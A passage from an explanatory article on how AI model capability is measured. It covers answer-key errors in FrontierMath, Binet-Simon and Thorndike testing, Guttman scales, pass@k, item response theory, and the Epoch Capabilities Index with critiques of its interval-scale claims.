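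Models generally score higher on version 2. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at its release with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a version 1 record of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, set by GPT-5.4 Pro.

The rise from 50% to 87% can't be taken as progress between the two models. If GPT-5.4 Pro matched none of the faulty keys on Tiers 1–3, all of its 50% came from the 57% of problems that were sound, so its accuracy on those was already about 87%. If it scored as well on the faulty problems as on the sound ones, its accuracy on the sound ones was 50%. The true figure lies in between, because some errors probably left the original key usable.

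Version 2 seems to have far fewer wrong answer keys, at least in Tier 4, its hardest tier. GPT-6 Astra later scored 98% on that tier, so at most about one key there is wrong, unless some of the model's answers matched wrong keys.

### The level of scores and the order of models

Wrong keys can reverse the order of two models only if the worse model matches more of them. The observed gap between the models is (1−e)(a₁−a₂) + e(g₁−g₂), where e is the share of keys that are wrong, a is a model's true accuracy, and g is the share of wrong keys it matches. If 30% of the keys are wrong, a model that is truly 10 points worse must match the wrong keys over 23 percentage points more often to tie, while a model that is 2 points worse needs to match them about 5 points more often. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 93% that matches 5% of the wrong keys scores 66.6%, while a 95% model that matches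 none scores 66.5%.

A worse model could plausibly gain such an advantage in two ways. It may make the same mistakes as the question writers, which a stronger model would avoid. Or its developer may have trained it on the answer keys, so that it repeats wrong answers along with right ones. The second is a concern with FrontierMath because OpenAI has the solutions to many of the problems. But Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems to which OpenAI had access and 10 of the 20 that Epoch withheld, which is the opposite of the pattern that memorising the keys would produce.

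An earlier correction shows how errors affect the ranking of models with similar scores. In January 2026, Epoch fixed two of Tier 4's 48 unpublished problems, one with a faulty grader and one with a faulty problem statement. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting each gained credit for both problems, which raised their scores by about 4 percentage points. GPT-5 Pro and two other settings of GPT-5.2 gained credit for one, and no other model gained anything. The errors had understated the strongest models' lead and lowered the "high" setting's score by 2 points relative to "xhigh", which runs the same model with more effort. Epoch reran the second problem only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, so weaker models could not gain from that correction.

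The full audit corrected far more problems, yet Bogaart and colleagues describe the order of models on version 2 as similar to the order on version 1. Wrong answer keys therefore distort scores more than rankings. FrontierMath still put models in roughly the right order with over 40% of its problems faulty, but its scores were badly misleading about how much of the mathematics the models could do. A lead of a few points on such a test could still be the result of wrong keys.

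## Why solving a hard question counts as evidence about easier ones

Ranking models by the hardest question they have solved assumes that a model that solves a hard question can also solve easier ones. Without that assumption, a model's hardest correct answer is evidence only about that one question, even if the answer key is perfect.

Solving a hard question sometimes requires solving easier ones. Multiplying 34 by 27 on paper involves 7 × 4 and several additions, so someone who gets the product right can presumably do those too. Most questions in a general test aren't related in this way. For example, knowing how many tendons a bone near a hummingbird's tail supports doesn't require algebra. The link between such questions is only statistical. People who correctly answer questions that most others miss tend to do well on easier ones too, but the strength of this tendency depends on the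 questions and on who is answering them.

### Binet and Simon's mental age

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. In 1904 the French government set up a commission on schooling for children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon wanted a better way to identify these children than doctors' impressions. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), a translation of their papers from 1905 to 1911, describes a series of short tests arranged by the age at which children usually pass them. In the 1908 version, naming four colours was a test for age eight and giving change from 20 sous was a test for age nine.

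Binet and Simon wanted to find, for each age, one test that separates the tests a child passes from those the child fails, but they concluded that no such test exists. Success declined gradually as the tests got harder. Ten nine-year-olds failed 6 of 50 attempts at the nine-year tests and 14 of 50 at the ten-year tests. Individual children also passed hard tests and failed easier ones. A seven-year-old called René gave the right change from 20 sous but did not know the name for green. Binet and Simon thought that children's abilities develop unevenly, and that a child can fail any one test through a moment's inattention.

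They therefore calculated a child's mental age from many tests. The 1908 rule started from the highest age for which the child passed all the tests or all but one, then added one year for five passes above that level and two years for ten. The 1911 rule started from an age at which the child passed every test and added a fifth of a year for each test passed beyond it. In their example, an eight-year-old passes all the six-year tests, two for age seven, three for age eight, two for age nine and one for age ten. The eight extra passes add 1.6 years, giving a mental age of 7.6, whereas ranking the child by the hardest test passed would give ten.

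Binet and Simon admitted that their rule was partly arbitrary and that a different one could give quite different results. They also warned against trusting the fraction, because it changed noticeably from one examination to the next. But they found that whole groups of tests were in a sensible order. None of the 70 children whose answers they checked missed the standard for one age but met the standard for a higher age.

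Examiners also had to test a wide enough range. According to the *Condensed Guide for the Stanford Revision*, a manual for an American version of the scale, a thorough examination includes at least one year with no failures and one with no successes. A benchmark of only very hard questions lacks this lower end, so its results can't confirm that a model is reliable on easier ones.

### Thorndike's level, range and speed

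Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues (1927), in *The Measurement of Intelligence*, separated three things that intelligence tests usually combined in one score. Level is how hard a task a person can do, range is how many tasks of the same difficulty they can do, and speed is how quickly they do them. They considered level by far the most important because nothing can replace it. If the best available person can do only half the tasks at some level, an employer can hire others for the rest, but hiring more people doesn't help when nobody can do tasks at the next level. Much of the interest in the hardest question a model can solve comes from the same reasoning.

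Thorndike and colleagues defined a task as harder for a group if fewer of its members can do it, subject to two conditions. People must have enough time that extra time would not produce more successes, since otherwise a task may look hard only because it is long. Those who succeed must also be more able on the whole than those who fail, which excludes questions that mislead able people. Success rates can also be misleading when people reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. Students who have never learned about exponents may take 4^½ to mean half of 4 and correctly answer 2, but take 4⁻¹ to mean 4 − 1 and wrongly answer 3. The second question would then look much harder, although these students understand neither. Thorndike and colleagues also complained that people call a question hard when it is merely obscure, which is a fair worry about some of the trivia that Humanity's Last Exam allows.

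Measuring people by the hardest thing they can do makes sense for the high jump, but it may not work for intellectual tasks, which are too varied and specialised. Someone who can jump over a bar at six feet can surely clear one at five feet ten, because the two jumps are nearly the same activity. But a problem in topology has little in common with one in organic chemistry.

They solved this by defining each level with a block of 40 short tasks: ten sentences to complete, ten arithmetic problems, ten vocabulary items and ten tests of understanding instructions or passages. A person passed a level by getting at least 20 of the 40 right. With levels defined this way, passing one was good evidence that a person could pass the level below. Of 240 college graduates, 103 failed one of the hardest levels, and only 4 of those passed the next level up. Of 246 ninth-graders, 93 failed a middle level,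 and 9 of those passed the next.

After correction for measurement error, the correlation between level and range was about 1 in several groups, so a person who could do harder tasks could also do more tasks at any given level. The correlation between level and speed was just under 0.5, which is too low for speed on easy tasks to substitute for level.

These correlations probably overstate how orderly abilities are in general. Thorndike and colleagues calculated level and range from the same answers, and some of the corrected correlations came out above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Every level also had the same mix of verbal and numerical tasks, and the researchers expected a weaker relationship if pictures and questions about music and art replaced half of that mix. Their students had also gone through schools that teach easy material before hard material. A language model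 learns from texts of every level at once, so there is less reason to expect it to master things in that order.

### Guttman's cumulative scale

The sociologist Louis Guttman published a stricter version of the assumption in 1944. Kumkale's *Guttman Scale* explains that in a perfect scale, a positive response to a higher item implies a positive response to every lower one. For instance, anyone who can subtract can also add. The number of right answers then determines which answers were right, so someone with three right answers must have solved the three easiest questions. Five questions have 32 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, but a perfect scale allows only six.

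Real answers rarely fit perfectly, so researchers measure how close they come. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, gives the coefficient of reproducibility as

coefficient = 1 − errors / total responses,

with 0.90 as the usual minimum for an acceptable scale. An error is an answer that differs from the one the scale predicts. Suppose four models answer five questions, which human success rates have already put in order from easy to hard:

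| Model | Answers, easy to hard (1 = right) | Number solved | Hardest solved | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11111 | 5 | 5th | 0 |
| B | 11110 | 4 | 4th | 0 |
| C | 11100 | 3 | 3rd | 0 |
| D | 11001 | 3 | 5th | 2 |

Model D has three right answers, so the scale predicts 11100. Its third and fifth answers differ from that pattern, which makes two errors in 20 responses and a coefficient of 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. The coefficient depends on how errors are counted. Guttman looked for the arrangement with the fewest errors, and changing only D's last answer would make its pattern 11000, which a perfect scale allows. That method counts one error and gives a coefficient of 0.95.

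Model D ties with A for first place when models are ranked by the hardest question they solved, but ties with C for last when they are ranked by the number they solved. D may have a strength that the third and fourth questions don't test, or it may have been lucky on the fifth. These 20 answers are too few to tell which.

A coefficient of 0.90 is also less impressive than it sounds, because predicting the more common result on each question, without knowing anything about the individual models, would get 15 of the 20 answers right. (Two questions split evenly, so either prediction gets half of those.) The scale therefore reduces the errors from five to two. Linacre describes a "coefficient of scalability", proposed by Herbert Menzel in 1953, that takes this into account. Here it is 1 − 2/5 = 0.60, at the bottom of the 0.60 to 0.65 range that Menzel suggested as a minimum. Kenny and Rubin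 (1977), in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*, developed two more ways to estimate how much reproducibility would arise by chance.

The coefficient also depends on which test-takers are included. In simulations, Linacre found that it rises when people's abilities are more spread out but hardly depends on the number of questions or people. A table of results from GPT-2 to the best models of 2026 would look very orderly, because the weak models fail almost everything and the strong ones solve almost everything. Results on the same questions could look much less orderly for five leading models with similar scores, where a ranking is most needed.

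### How often a weak model solves something hard

The hardest question a model has solved is a poor measure of its ability because it depends on a single answer. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each question at the top level of a test, and that its successes are independent. Its chance of solving at least one of n questions is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for 10 questions and 87% for 100. The model is equally weak in both cases, but on the longer test it will probably be listed as having reached the top level.

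Adding questions normally makes a test more accurate. This model's expected accuracy at the top level is 2% on either test, and the estimate is more precise with 100 questions. But the hardest question the model answers correctly becomes a worse measure as questions are added, because each one is another chance for a lucky correct answer.

Testing more models has the same effect on records. If ten companies each run an equally weak model on the ten top-level questions, the chance that at least one model solves at least one question is again 87%. Whichever model succeeds will rank first, although it is no better than the other nine.

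Lucky successes are much more common on multiple-choice questions than on questions that require an exact answer. On questions with four options, such as those in GPQA Diamond, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of getting at least one of the ten hardest right.

The measure also leaves out most of the useful information. A model that solves one of the ten hardest questions ties with a model that solves nine of them.

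A single success can still be informative. If a model produces a correct proof of a famous open conjecture, the proof shows that the model can solve at least that problem, since there is almost no chance of writing a long valid proof by accident. It is much weaker evidence about how often the model would solve other problems of similar difficulty, particularly if nobody has published the failures.

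### Repeated attempts

Language models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so the same model can fail a question once and solve it the next time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 2%, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 18% and pass@100 is 87%. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the model makes 100 attempts at one question instead of one attempt at each of 100 questions.

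The formula applies to each question separately, so using a model's average accuracy in it can give badly wrong results. Suppose one model always solves the same 20 of 100 questions and never solves the others, while a second model has a 20% chance on every question. Both have a pass@1 of 20%, but with ten attempts the first model still scores 20% and the second scores 89%. The order reverses for pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct, which is p^k for each question. With ten attempts, the first model's pass^k is 20% and the second's is nearly zero.

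The results of the human teams in the FrontierMath contest at MIT fit the first model better. The average team solved 19% of the problems. If each of the eight teams had had an independent 19% chance on every problem, together they would have solved about 80%, but they actually solved about 35%. The teams mostly solved the same problems, so extra attempts added much less than they would have if they had been independent.

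In practice, evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. If c of n attempts at a question succeeded, the standard estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting p = 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 67%. The simpler formula is too low on average when p comes from only a few attempts.

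Pass@k is a reasonable measure when someone can easily recognise a correct answer. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker can request 100 proofs and keep one that works, but a patient given 100 different diagnoses, one of them right, is not much better off. For most questions in these benchmarks, only the organisers have the answer key, so pass@100 measures whether a model can produce a correct answer, even if a user couldn't tell which answer to rely on.

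A fair comparison must give both models the same number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a company that reports the best of ten attempts will score about 65%, while a rival that reports a single attempt will score 10%, even if the two models are identical. Evaluators also need to specify who chooses the final answer. A system that generates ten answers and submits the one it considers best makes one submission but uses as much computing as ten attempts.

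Models need comparable compute as well as an equal number of attempts. Companies sell the same model at several effort settings, and a higher setting lets it reason for longer before it answers. The models' tools also have to be comparable. A model with Python can test thousands of cases that another would have to reason about, and a model with web search may find the answer online. When a product always comes with its own tools, it makes sense to test the whole system, but the rank then applies to the system and not to the model alone.

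One can also increase the budget until the score stops rising, rather than fixing it, as Thorndike and colleagues' definition of difficulty requires for time. They recognised that this can't be taken literally, and saw no point in leaving children with an unfinished sentence for ten hours just because, once in ten thousand times, a child would fail for nine hours and succeed in the tenth. The problem is greater with models, because a model that keeps trying will eventually solve any question it has a nonzero chance of solving. At 2% per attempt, 228 attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one success. With no limit on attempts, ranking models by the hardest question they ever solve would only separate questions a model can sometimes solve from those it never can.

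### The level at which half are solved

The usual definition of ability, the difficulty at which a model solves half the questions, largely avoids these problems. Thorndike and colleagues already used this standard when they required 20 of 40 tasks for a pass. This standard makes flukes nearly irrelevant, because a model with a 2% chance of solving each question has less than one chance in a million of solving at least five out of ten.

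Suppose two models each attempt ten questions at each of five levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 31 |
| Model Y | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 31 |

Models X and Y have the same overall accuracy, 62%, and both have solved at least one question at level 5. But X's accuracy falls from 70% at level 3 to 40% at level 4, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% at about level 3.7. Y's accuracy falls from 60% at level 4 to 40% at level 5 and crosses 50% at level 4.5, so Y ranks higher.

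The choice of 50% matters, because at 80% X reaches level 2.5 and Y only level 1. X is the better choice for someone who wants dependable answers to fairly easy questions, and Y for someone who needs help with hard questions and can check the answers. Thorndike and colleagues treated the percentage as a convention and mentioned 60% and 90% as alternatives. 50% is convenient because the success rate usually falls fastest with difficulty around that point, so an error in measuring it changes the estimated level least. Multiple-choice tests should use a higher standard to allow for guessing, such as 62.5% for four options, which is halfway between the 25% expected from guessing and a perfect score.

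Ten questions per level are too few for a precise result. A model with a true success rate of 40% will get at least half of ten questions right 37% of the time. With 100 questions, this happens about 3% of the time. A longer test therefore improves this measure, but it makes ranking models by their hardest success less reliable.

The decimals in 3.7 and 4.5 also depend on the levels being equally spaced. If the gap between levels 4 and 5 is much larger than the gap between levels 3 and 4, Y's lead is larger than it looks. Thorndike and colleagues called turning such ranks into amounts the fundamental problem of mental measurement, and they devoted most of their book to solving it.

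Using the halfway point still assumes that a model's success rate falls as difficulty rises, though the model no longer has to solve every question easier than its hardest success. A model that solved 9, 4, 8, 3 and 0 questions at the five levels would cross 50% three times, so it would have no single level. Only testing can show whether real models behave like this on questions ordered by human difficulty. When success does fall steadily, item response theory can estimate the halfway point from each question's difficulty, so nobody has to sort the questions into levels.

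## Estimating ability and difficulty from answers

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took exams of different difficulty. It estimates both ability and difficulty using a formula for the chance of a right answer.

### The one-parameter formula

The simplest version gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. The chance of a correct answer is

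P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where e is about 2.718. Suppose a model has an ability of 2. On a question with a difficulty of 2, the exponent is zero and the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. On a harder question, with b = 3, it is 1/(1 + 2.718), or 27%. On an easy one, with b = 0, it is 1/(1 + 0.135), or 88%. Ability and difficulty are therefore on the same scale.

Each one-unit drop in difficulty, b, multiplies the odds of success by e. This model's odds are 1 to 1 at b = 2, about 2.7 to 1 at b = 1 and 7.4 to 1 at b = 0. Chess Elo ratings use the same equation, with the opponent's strength in place of the question's difficulty.

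We can compare the difficulty of two questions without knowing any model's ability. Suppose 100 models solve exactly one of questions A and B, and 73 of them solve A. A model with ability θ has odds e^(θ − b_A) of solving A and e^(θ − b_B) of solving B, so it is e^(b_B − b_A) times as likely to solve only A as to solve only B, whatever θ is. The observed ratio is 73/27, which is about e, so B is about one unit harder than A. The share of models that solve a question, by contrast, depends on the models' abilities.

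Once the difficulties are known, the number of questions a model gets right determines its estimated ability. For example, suppose a model gets three questions right out of five, with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The formula predicts 2.5 right answers for an ability of 0, 2.9 for 0.5 and 3.0 for 0.6, so the model's estimated ability is about 0.6.

Neither the abilities nor the difficulties are known at the start. A computer begins with guesses, such as zero for everything, and adjusts them until the models' actual answers are as probable as possible. Only the difference θ − b enters the formula, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and analysts choose it by convention.

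### Questions that no model solves

A question that every model fails has no finite difficulty estimate. Suppose ten models with an ability of 2 all fail it. The probability of ten failures would be 28% if the question's difficulty were 4, 83% if it were 6, and 98% if it were 8. This probability keeps rising with difficulty, so no finite value fits best. For the same reason, the difficulty estimate for a question that every model passes has no lower limit, and the ability estimate for a model with a perfect score has no upper limit.

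Software usually avoids infinite estimates by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely. For a question that no model has solved, the resulting estimate depends on that assumption, because the answers show only that its difficulty is probably above a certain level. Item response theory therefore can't rank these questions, although they would matter most for ranking stronger models.

### Discrimination and guessing

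The one-parameter formula assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well. A second parameter, the discrimination a, removes this assumption:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

If a question's discrimination parameter a is 0.5, a model one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 62% of the time and a model one unit below it succeeds 38% of the time, a gap of 24 points. If a is 2, the rates are 88% and 12%, a gap of 76 points. A low value can mean that luck or obscure knowledge decides the answer. A negative value means that better models do worse, possibly because the answer key is wrong and weaker models happen to match it. Including this parameter makes the unit of the scale arbitrary too, since doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every a leaves the predictions unchanged.

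Multiple-choice questions need a third parameter, which raises the bottom of the curve to the success rate expected from guessing. Analysts can also lower the top of the curve to allow for wrong answer keys. Without that correction, if 30% of the keys were wrong, a perfect model would score 70% and would seem to be only 0.85 units above the test's difficulty (at a discrimination of 1).

### Equal accuracy and different ability

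When all models answer the same questions, the one-parameter formula estimates each model's ability only from how many it gets right. Models X and Y both solved 31 of 50 questions, so they would get the same ability estimate, even though X's success rate fell to 50% at level 3.7 and Y's at level 4.5. The formula assumes that success falls equally fast for every model as questions get harder, but Y's fell more slowly than X's.

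With the two-parameter formula, a model's estimated ability depends on which questions it gets right. Suppose four questions all have a difficulty of 0, but two have a discrimination of 2 and the other two 0.5. One model solves only the first pair and another solves only the second pair. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but their best-fitting abilities are 0.86 and −0.86. Weak models rarely solve the high-discrimination questions, so solving one is strong evidence of ability, while even strong models often fail the other two.

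In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) use this property to argue that evaluators should define capability before they report a score. Average accuracy treats every question as equally informative, item response theory weights questions by how well they separate models, and other methods estimate a level for each skill. Jo and Wilson don't think any of these methods is the correct one, but warn that the results are not interchangeable.

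The experiment covered seven small open models and eight tasks, with several wordings of each question. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, checking whether any word in a list belongs to a category and spotting sarcasm, but its estimated ability was higher on the first because those questions were harder. Even the one-parameter formula can produce this result, because the two accuracies came from different questions. The order of the models was mostly the same by accuracy and by ability, so the choice of method in this experiment affected the gaps between models more than their ranks.

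Jo and Wilson also question the assumption, shared by all these methods, that the remaining errors are random once ability and difficulty are accounted for. But a language model's answers shift systematically with the wording of a question, the instructions before it and the settings for generating text. A benchmark usually has one wording per question, and the same people or process often produced all the questions. If a model handles that style badly, it will lose points throughout the test, and adding more questions in the same style won't correct this.

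### Where a test is precise

A question is most informative about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of solving it. Statisticians call this measure information, and for one question it equals a²P(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of success. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table compares two tests of 100 questions, all with a discrimination of 1. In the first, all the questions have the same difficulty, and in the second, their difficulties are spread evenly over a range of ten units.

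| Distance of the model from the middle of the test | Standard error, all questions at one difficulty | Standard error, questions spread over ten units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 0.45 |

The first test is better for comparing models whose ability is close to its difficulty, and the second is better for comparing models of very different ability. A test of only extremely hard questions is like the first, but so difficult that most models are several units below it. Those models score a few per cent, which gives little information about how far below they are.

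The same thing happens near a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath corresponds to 42 of 43 problems. If all 43 were equally difficult, solving 42 instead of 41 would raise the estimated ability by 0.7 units, while solving 22 instead of 21 would raise it by only 0.1. One lucky answer or one error in the answer key therefore changes the estimate about eight times as much near a perfect score as in the middle.

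### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In the version that Ho and colleagues describe, a model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals D should score 50%. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from solving almost none to almost all of them over a short range of capability.

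Overlapping results link models that took different tests. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model P scores 50% on it, so P's capability is 0. Q scores 88%, so Q's capability is 2. Q also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. R took only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so R's capability is 3, which is three units above P's even though P and R have no test in common.

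This comparison depends entirely on Q. If Q's developer had trained it specially for the easy benchmark, the estimates of the hard benchmark's difficulty and R's ability would both be too high. The real index has many such links, so it is less sensitive to any one of them. Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks that AI companies report in their own announcements with benchmarks they don't report. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the rate they measured, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

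Ho and colleagues estimated 253 values from 1,324 scores, which is still only about five scores per value. They used average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. One drawback of averages is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues also suspect that the newest and hardest benchmarks look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them yet.

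The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so that benchmarks near its level determine its position. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% become 0.1% and 99.9% because the statistical method can't handle either extreme.

The same page compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

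### Values and trend in 2026

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each value. These are some of the record-holders as the index stood on September 1, 2026:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
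| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The two models that fix the scale have no interval, and the other models' intervals describe their positions relative to those two. The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the record rose by 6 points a year. Extending the faster trend gives about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that range.

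Some of that apparent jump may come from refitting the scale, since GPT-6 Astra's value rose by three points between Lee's report and November. If the refit also raised Fable 5.2's value by three points, it would have scored about 171 on the scale used for the forecast, well inside the interval.

The size of the earlier acceleration is also uncertain. In their 2025 data, Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models. But when they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

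### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Comparing 14 points a year with 6 makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. A scale with this property is called an interval scale. Celsius is one, since the change from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the change from 20 to 30. Epoch AI describes its index as linear in this sense, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

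In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. He accepts that the measures put models in roughly the right order, but says the distances between them come from the statisticians' assumptions.

One such assumption is the shape of the curve. With the formula above and a slope of 1, moving from 50% to 88% on a benchmark is a gain of 2 units, and moving from 88% to 98% is a gain of 1.9. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, the first gain would be nearly four times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, which fit the data about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation in scores.

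This matters little for the index as a whole. A model near the top of one benchmark has usually also taken a harder one, where it scores closer to the middle and the two curves agree better. Lewis considers the problem relatively minor. He found a correlation of about 0.97 between the index and the models' plain rank order, and expects that a different curve would change small gaps but leave the overall picture similar.

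He is more concerned about the benchmarks, because people design them to separate whichever models are current. If new benchmarks separate models more sharply than old ones, scores on the new tests will rise faster even when capability rises steadily. The index can distinguish this effect from faster progress in capability only because it assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. If the shapes can differ freely, the data determines the order of the models but not the distances between them.

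Lewis finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the main strengths of reasoning models. He suggests that this change in benchmarks could explain at least part of the apparent acceleration, which happened at about the same time. Results on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, give some support to this explanation because they showed no acceleration.

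The evidence is suggestive at best, as Lewis himself says. The formula may have correctly accounted for the steeper slopes, in which case the acceleration is real. The older benchmarks may also look shallow only because most of the models in the data score near those benchmarks' ceilings.

Even if all the statistical assumptions were true, the equal steps in the one-parameter formula would be steps in the odds of answering questions correctly, which may not be equal steps in ability. A pupil who gets six out of ten in a maths test isn't necessarily 50% better at maths than one who gets four. Converting the scores to odds makes the arithmetic more consistent, but it doesn't establish how much mathematical skill a given change in odds represents.

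An early version of the index put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though many people had found the jump to GPT-5 less impressive than the jump to GPT-4. In a passage that Lewis quotes, Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel gradual, or that sparse data made the estimates for the oldest models unreliable. Lewis thinks the distances never measured impressiveness.

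Lewis also raises a paradox from the psychologist Joel Michell. The answers on a perfect Guttman scale give an order but no distances, because they don't show whether the next question is slightly or much harder. Item response theory gets its distances from irregular answers, such as a model's occasional success on a question above its level, so the measurement oddly loses its unit as the answers become more orderly. Lewis's defence is that a gradual change in the chance of success carries more information than a sudden one. This works only if the irregularity reflects ability rather than noise.

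The best reply to Lewis is to interpret equal steps on the index more narrowly, as multiplying a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. On ARC-AGI, a gain of 10 index points multiplies the odds by about 8, whether the model starts at 130 or at 150. On WeirdML, the same gain multiplies them by about 2.2. Results from new models can confirm or refute these predictions, and for benchmarks with more than 40 scores the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI also notes that other quantities of interest need not be linear in the index. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could complete.

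That reply justifies using the index to forecast benchmark scores, but it doesn't support the claim about equally impressive gains. If each 5-point step doubles the length of task a model can complete, each step adds as many hours as all the earlier steps combined. The index and the task length can't both rise in proportion to the same underlying capability, and benchmark scores alone can't show which of them does, if either. Lewis concedes that people can still compare very unequal gaps with some confidence, but the claim that progress more than doubled in speed depends on the exact ratio of two distances.

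### A scale made only from models

All the difficulties on such a scale come from a population of models. ARC-AGI's difficulty of 145.4 means that a model at that level should solve about half of it, but doesn't measure how many people could. The category task that Jo and Wilson rated as harder than spotting sarcasm comes from LMEntry, a collection of language tasks that most adults would find easy. When SimpleBench, one of Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks, appeared in 2024, people without special training beat the leading models on it.

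Adding people to the data as another model wouldn't solve this. Ordinary adults' scores would imply high ability on SimpleBench and low ability on GPQA, where even skilled non-experts got most questions wrong. The formula would average the two into an ability estimate that predicts neither score well. Lewis expects the same problem if language models took human IQ tests, since a single scale works well only for test-takers with roughly similar strengths.

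An index of 174 therefore doesn't show whether a model is above or below human level. Hong's office tasks allow a more direct comparison with people because they use an employee standard. To relate the scale to human ability, researchers have to measure how well people answer the questions and anchor the difficulties to those results.

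## Scales based on the share of people who would succeed

If we measure a question's difficulty by the share of people who could answer it, the result doesn't depend on which models exist. Differences in difficulty are also easy to interpret. If one person in ten can answer one question and one in a thousand can answer a harder one, a hundred times as many people can answer the first.

### The ADeLe scales

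The most developed scheme of this kind is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and attention, and five cover knowledge of the sciences, the humanities and everyday customs. The other two measure how unusual the question is (atypicality) and its volume, which grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer.

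Each scale measures one kind of demand, from 0 for a question that makes no such demand to 5 for anything harder than level 4. A written rubric describes each level and gives three example tasks. If Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, a question about where Sally will look for it may be level 4 on understanding other minds and level 0 on quantitative reasoning.

About a tenth as many people should succeed at each level as at the one below. Zhou and colleagues started with knowledge, where levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high, undergraduate and graduate school. Using OECD figures on how many people complete each stage, and allowing for specialisation, they judged that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l. They then extended this rule of thumb to the other scales.

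If p is the share of people who would succeed and B is the factor between levels, called the base, a question's level is

L = −log_B(p).

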